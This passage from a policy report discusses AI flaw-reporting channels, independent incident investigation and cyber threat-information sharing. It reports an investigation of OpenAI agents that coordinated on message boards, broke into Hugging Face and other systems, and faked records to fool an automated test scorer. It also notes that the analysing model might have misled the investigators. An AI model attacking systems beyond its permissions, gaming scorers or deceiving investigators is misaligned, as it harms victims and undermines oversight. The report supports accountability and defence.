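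The 2026 survey shows that existing forms vary widely. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had four required fields, while one from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had at least 18. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and only one gave any guidance on child sexual abuse material.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and built FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems. A researcher answers six required questions, sees further ones only if they apply to her case, and can then send a single report to several developers, coordinators and databases. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs her to the authorities and does not accept the material.

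FLARE-AI went online as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. Zhu and colleagues said then that only a few organizations had agreed to receive its reports. Advising on a reporting form is also a much smaller commitment than responding to the reports submitted through it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to go further by grading every report on one public scale, setting a deadline for fixes and paying researchers from a fund the developers share. Companies would lose control over how serious their flaws appear, which is a good argument for the idea but also a reason to expect them to resist it.

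### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Reporting channels work for flaws that the public can find, but nobody outside OpenAI could have learned why its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without seeing the company's records. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

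The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

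OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. Nearly everything the investigators read came from the last seven of those 18 days. The investigation therefore left out the agents' earlier message boards and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
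- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behavior? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or how well the company had investigated the incident and planned its repairs. They also agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. A wider investigation might have found the takeover of the German wiki before outsiders revealed it.

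In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why the company had supplied data for such a short period and whether it had refused any requests (Blumenthal, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators "did a good job" but hardly touched on OpenAI's organizational failures, which they had agreed not to address.

#### What the invitation achieved

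The access was still valuable. On the first visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. They could then establish that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

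They also reported that at least 7% of the agents' transcripts contained some faked records, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary with the same title as the full report, that the faking was mostly meant to fool the test's automated scorer and only rarely seemed meant to deceive people. This somewhat weakens the argument that the breach met the deception test in California's law.

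The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The transcripts were far too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

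In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them. But the hope of being invited back influenced the report even though the company was cooperative and the investigators were frank, and with a less cooperative company there would have been no report.

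### Making access compulsory

Arnold and Llerena want a federal investigator, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, that could investigate without being invited. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports the limits they propose to protect developers. An investigation would open only after a defined trigger, cover only the incident and keep certain information confidential. One agency would take the lead so that a company would not face several inquiries at once.

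Others favor routine audits. Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent auditing mandatory. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require security audits by firms accredited by the Commerce Department (Reuters (2026)). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes adding a safe harbor for the companies themselves. It would reduce or waive penalties for companies that find a violation through an audit, disclose it promptly and correct it, except in serious or bad-faith cases.

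Independent research would still be needed alongside audits, because researchers can investigate problems outside what the law or a contract tells an auditor to check. A legislature could protect that freedom by writing a safe harbor into law. Two existing codes offer partial protection, but both are voluntary. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells developers to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. The EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against good-faith testing.

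Each outsider with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another possible way to reach it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a stronger reason to have outsiders work on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI, than to exclude them, because a model that can break into other companies is itself a security problem.

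The OpenAI investigation used a lot of computing power and took up the time of staff who were still dealing with the incident. A start-up would find that harder to bear. Lawmakers could require access only from large developers and only for serious incidents. A legal safe harbor would place little burden on companies of any size.

A criminal could misuse a safe harbor by claiming to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that a legal safe harbor protects only people who can show afterward that they followed the rules, so it wouldn't help a criminal in court. Checking afterward works less well for the technical safe harbor, because a company that sees an account asking about nerve agents has to decide at once whether to suspend it, and a wrong guess could do great harm. For the most dangerous subjects, advance vetting by a university or another independent body seems safer than an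 appeal after the fact. For tests of bias, privacy or bad medical advice, letting anyone try is much less risky.

Even compulsory access may reveal less about newer models. The investigators learned much of what they know from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week after the researchers' report appeared, and Blumenthal's letter cites their warnings that technical changes in the model could make similar investigations harder.

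## How AI developers, security bodies and governments share threat information

AI developers, security bodies and governments continuously exchange warnings so that one company can block an attack another has already seen. Nearly all of this sharing is voluntary, unlike incident reporting, and companies take part only if they trust that nobody will use the warnings they share against them. The US law meant to give them that assurance has lapsed twice and is due to expire again on December 11, 2026.

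### What they exchange

Suppose a developer finds forty accounts using its chatbot to write malware, all connecting through the same few servers. It can close the accounts, but the people behind them can move to a competitor's chatbot that afternoon. If the developer shares the server addresses and some typical prompts with its competitors, they can look for the same group.

| What companies share | Example | Who receives it | Does the 2015 US sharing law protect it? |
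|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack | The address of a server that thieves used to steal model weights | CISA, industry sharing centers, other developers | Yes |
| Patterns of misuse | Prompts typical of a group writing malware | Other developers, sometimes CISA | Probably for cyberattacks, probably not for biological weapons |
| Newly found flaws | A bug in a web browser, or a jailbreak | The software's maker, other developers, a federal clearinghouse | Yes for software bugs, unclear for many jailbreaks |
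| Dangerous capabilities | A test in which a model plans a cyberattack unaided | Other developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably not |

The answers in the last column depend on the law's definition of a "cyber threat indicator", which is roughly any information needed to identify a threat to a computer system or a weakness in one. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen doesn't fit that definition.

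### The law that protects sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. It also exempts the shared information from public-records requests. Before sharing, a company must remove personal details unrelated to the threat, and governments may not use what they receive to regulate the company's lawful activities. The Act is separate from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency with the same initials.

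The protections in the federal cyber information-sharing law lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress has since extended the law through short-term funding bills. A House bill introduced on December 8 would extend it again while funding the government through March 19, 2027 (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

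A ten-year renewal has support in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants the law to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control in January, which should make a long renewal easier.

It is not clear how much the lapses have mattered. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a November letter in which a coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress for lasting protection, arguing that defenders share quickly only when they are certain of the law. But Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new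 organizations from starting to share. If he is right, companies that already trust each other keep sharing without legal protection, at least for a few weeks, while newcomers, including most AI developers, hesitate.

The law also predates today's AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in November that experts see uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He suggests renewing the law unchanged for a few years while Congress works on the definitions. That seems sensible given how long the renewal alone has taken.

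### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern". These capabilities include helping with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking and acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits how members use the information they receive. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a competitor may turn it into training examples that teach its own model to refuse. It may also use it to design tests, improve its monitoring or prepare for incidents. All nine permitted uses concern safety or security, so a member could not use news of a competitor's unreleased model to plan a product launch.

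This restriction is partly a response to antitrust law, which can punish competitors who exchange commercial plans. A server address reveals almost nothing about a company's business, but news that a model in training has become much better at hacking may reveal roughly how capable the next product will be. If six leading developers shared such news and then all delayed their releases, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to do so. The Forum built legal and technical safeguards so that members could speak frankly without breaking competition law.

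The Frontier Model Forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies. Its undated progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. These benefits are plausible, but the Forum's May 2026 brief gives no count of warnings sent or attacks stopped. The full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it, as the online forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out.

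OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' message board more than a month before the Hugging Face breach. Because the agreement covers model autonomy, OpenAI could have warned the other members to check their own systems. Neither OpenAI nor the Forum has said publicly whether OpenAI did so.

Companies outside the Forum, including SpaceX and all Chinese developers, don't receive these warnings. The Forum wants to admit more frontier companies and is exploring ways to share information with governments. Each new member would make the warnings more useful but would also increase the risk of a leak.

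### CISA's playbook and the missing AI center

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025. It describes how AI developers and companies that use AI can voluntarily share information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments. The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024 in which participants talked through an invented incident, according to the Virginia Fusion Center's *CISA Launches Playbook To Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*.

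A company that follows the playbook would tell CISA which AI system an attacker had targeted, how it detected the attack and what traces the attacker left. CISA can compare this information with other reports and warn likely targets. The sender can mark a document with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that range from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The labels have no legal force of their own, so the sender has to trust recipients to follow them.

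The playbook covers cybersecurity, so it is more useful for sharing information about attacks on models than about models that deceive their testers. It also depends on CISA having enough staff to read the information it receives and send out warnings. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA now issues fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a dedicated AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centers, which collect warnings from members and pass them on. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said the AI center was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No announcement of its opening appears to have followed.

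*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's threat-sharing center (IT-ISAC), questions the need for a new center for AI. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but a hospital under attack from an AI agent would probably turn first to the health sector's center, which it already belongs to. A separate AI center would be most useful for interpreting information that the existing centers can't, such as signs that a model is evading its monitors.

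Developers can also go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI industry's main contact in government. It has completed more than 40 evaluations of models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. These evaluations can show officials a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it, but only if the developer agrees to the test.

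### General cybersecurity laws that require reports

AI companies also run servers and sell software, so laws written for other industries can apply to them. Three are especially relevant.

| | US incident law (CIRCIA) | EU NIS2 Directive | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed in 2022, awaiting its final rule | In force through national laws | Reporting duty began September 11, 2026 |
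| Who reports | Operators of critical infrastructure | Mostly medium and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud services and data centers | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| What they report | Serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | Significant incidents affecting their services | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security |
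| First notice | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notice | Updates as facts emerge | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | None with a fixed date | One month after the 72-hour notice | 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or one month after the 72-hour notice for an incident |
| Recipient | CISA | National authority or response team | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

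CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule implementing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

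The final text of the DHS cyber incident reporting rule is not public, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so nobody outside government knows which companies it will cover. The 2024 proposal covered most organizations above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology. Large AI developers would probably have to report incidents if the final rule keeps that scope, but many companies asked for a narrower one.

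NIS2 doesn't list AI developers as a sector, but a developer that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider. EU rules for cloud providers treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident, so a developer could have to give notice of stolen model weights within 24 hours, even if the thief never used them. The American state laws would require no report until someone was hurt.

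The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products. It covers a coding assistant that people install on a computer, along with any remote service the assistant needs to work, but probably not a chatbot that people use only through a web page. Its reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before September 2026.

These laws cover attacks on AI companies much better than attacks by their models. CIRCIA and NIS2 require a report from the organization that suffers the incident, so if a runaway agent broke into a European cloud company, that company would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to. The Cyber Resilience Act could require a report from the maker of the software the agent exploited. But the Act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and lawyers could argue about whether an agent that nobody told to attack is malicious.

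### Flaws that AI models find in other people's software

AI models can now find software flaws faster than software makers can repair them. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes models such as Anthropic's Mythos writing working attack code as soon as they find a flaw. Software makers used to have some time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack, but they may now have almost none if an attacker has a similar model.

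#### OpenAI's disclosure policy

In September 2025, OpenAI published its policy on reporting other companies' flaws. An engineer reviews each flaw that an automated system finds before OpenAI reports it. The report describes the likely effect, the affected versions and, where possible, how to reproduce the problem.

Human review of a model's findings before they are reported protects the software maintainers who receive them. Suppose a model finds 300 possible flaws in a free software library maintained by two volunteers, and each flaw takes one volunteer two hours to check. If each volunteer works ten hours a week, checking them all will take 30 weeks, even if many turn out to be harmless.

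OpenAI doesn't commit to a deadline for publishing a software flaw and normally waits for the software maker's consent. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, if the maker doesn't respond or act, or if the law requires it. It may also report the flaw to CISA or a similar body. Waiting for consent is considerate to an overworked volunteer, but a large company can withhold consent to avoid embarrassment. Many security researchers set a 90-day limit for that reason. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy, so a software maker can't rely on it.

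#### Early access for defenders

Another approach is to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers can. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking ability. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

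These results support giving defenders a head start, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been repaired. But the number of flaws found matters less than how many the makers repaired and how soon users installed the repairs. For example, a hospital that takes six months to install a fix released in April remains exposed until October.

The US government has since adopted a similar idea in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and the government and the developer then choose those partners together. The director of the National Security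 Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

#### Gold Eagle

The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle (K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026)). The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with industry. When several companies use AI models to search the same software for flaws, Gold Eagle should keep them from repeating each other's work, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first. According to the White House (2026), it was already receiving reports of flaws when it launched.

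Gold Eagle can't order anyone to make repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run the program day to day or how sensitive data would be protected. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that security experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

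Companies also have legal worries. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that tells Gold Eagle about a flaw in its own systems could face regulatory action or lawsuits. An executive order can't grant the immunity that Congress can, so Gold Eagle may be less effective if the 2015 law lapses again.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

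The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they saw no immediate danger to the public.

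Coordinated disclosure usually depends on a maker who can write a fix. No single maker can fix a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method. Everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years, so a 90-day deadline would make little sense. The weaknesses do not affect newer American standards, which both companies plan to finish moving to in the first half of 2027.

The secrecy is justified for now, because publishing the methods could help someone read private messages or forge digital signatures before the replacement is complete. But it may not work for long. If two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third could too, and everyone now knows from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

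Secrecy also leaves others unsure how to respond. If a statement names no algorithm, a bank can't use it to decide which of its systems to replace first. According to Bloomingbit, Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Outsiders can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, also saw none. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

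Telling the US government first was reasonable, since it can warn the operators of sensitive networks. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications, and a secret weakness in encryption would help it do that. The US government has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Other countries have to trust that process or find the weakness themselves. Giving the details to several allied governments at once would reduce that problem but make a leak more likely.

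### How much should be compulsory?

Laws can make companies send documents, but they work poorly for the daily exchange of warnings, which depends on engineers being willing to phone a colleague at a competitor about something that looks odd.

Requiring companies to tell governments about unrepaired flaws also risks exposing those flaws to people who would exploit them. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and Western security researchers suspect that its intelligence services benefit from the reports. Many experts warned that the Cyber Resilience Act would create a collection of unrepaired flaws that would attract spies and thieves. The final Act lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries in exceptional cases, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

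Voluntary sharing fails when a company has a reason to withhold what it knows. If a developer's agent breaks into a server through an unknown flaw, the developer knows that the software's maker needs to hear about it, but telling the maker means admitting what the agent did. None of the laws described here clearly requires the developer to tell the maker. A narrow duty to tell the maker and the victim promptly would cover such cases without requiring the developer to send the technical details to many officials.

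Antitrust law gives companies less reason to withhold technical warnings than they sometimes suggest. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it wasn't written with dangerous AI capabilities in mind. Congress could extend the antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to information about those capabilities, while excluding prices, customers and release dates.

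A security firm with early access to a restricted model can sell better protection than a competitor without it. Large American companies were prominent among Project Glasswing's first partners. Executive Order 14409 asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools, but few have staff who could use them to repair software. These organizations would gain more from fixes that reach everyone at the same time. Developers should therefore favor partners who maintain widely used software over those who are just large customers, and publish how they chose.

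Duplicate filings add to the burden of mandatory reporting. Suppose thieves exploit a flaw in a developer's coding assistant and steal model weights and customers' conversations. In Europe, the developer might have to make up to six filings before any final reports: two within three days under the Cyber Resilience Act, two more under NIS2, one under data protection law and, if it has signed the AI Code of Practice, one to the AI Office within five days.

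Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes the same problem between American utilities and federal agencies. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has promised that the CIRCIA rule will fit existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports required by several EU laws. One form that reached every authority would save the most time in the first three days, when the engineers who write the reports are also trying to stop the attack.
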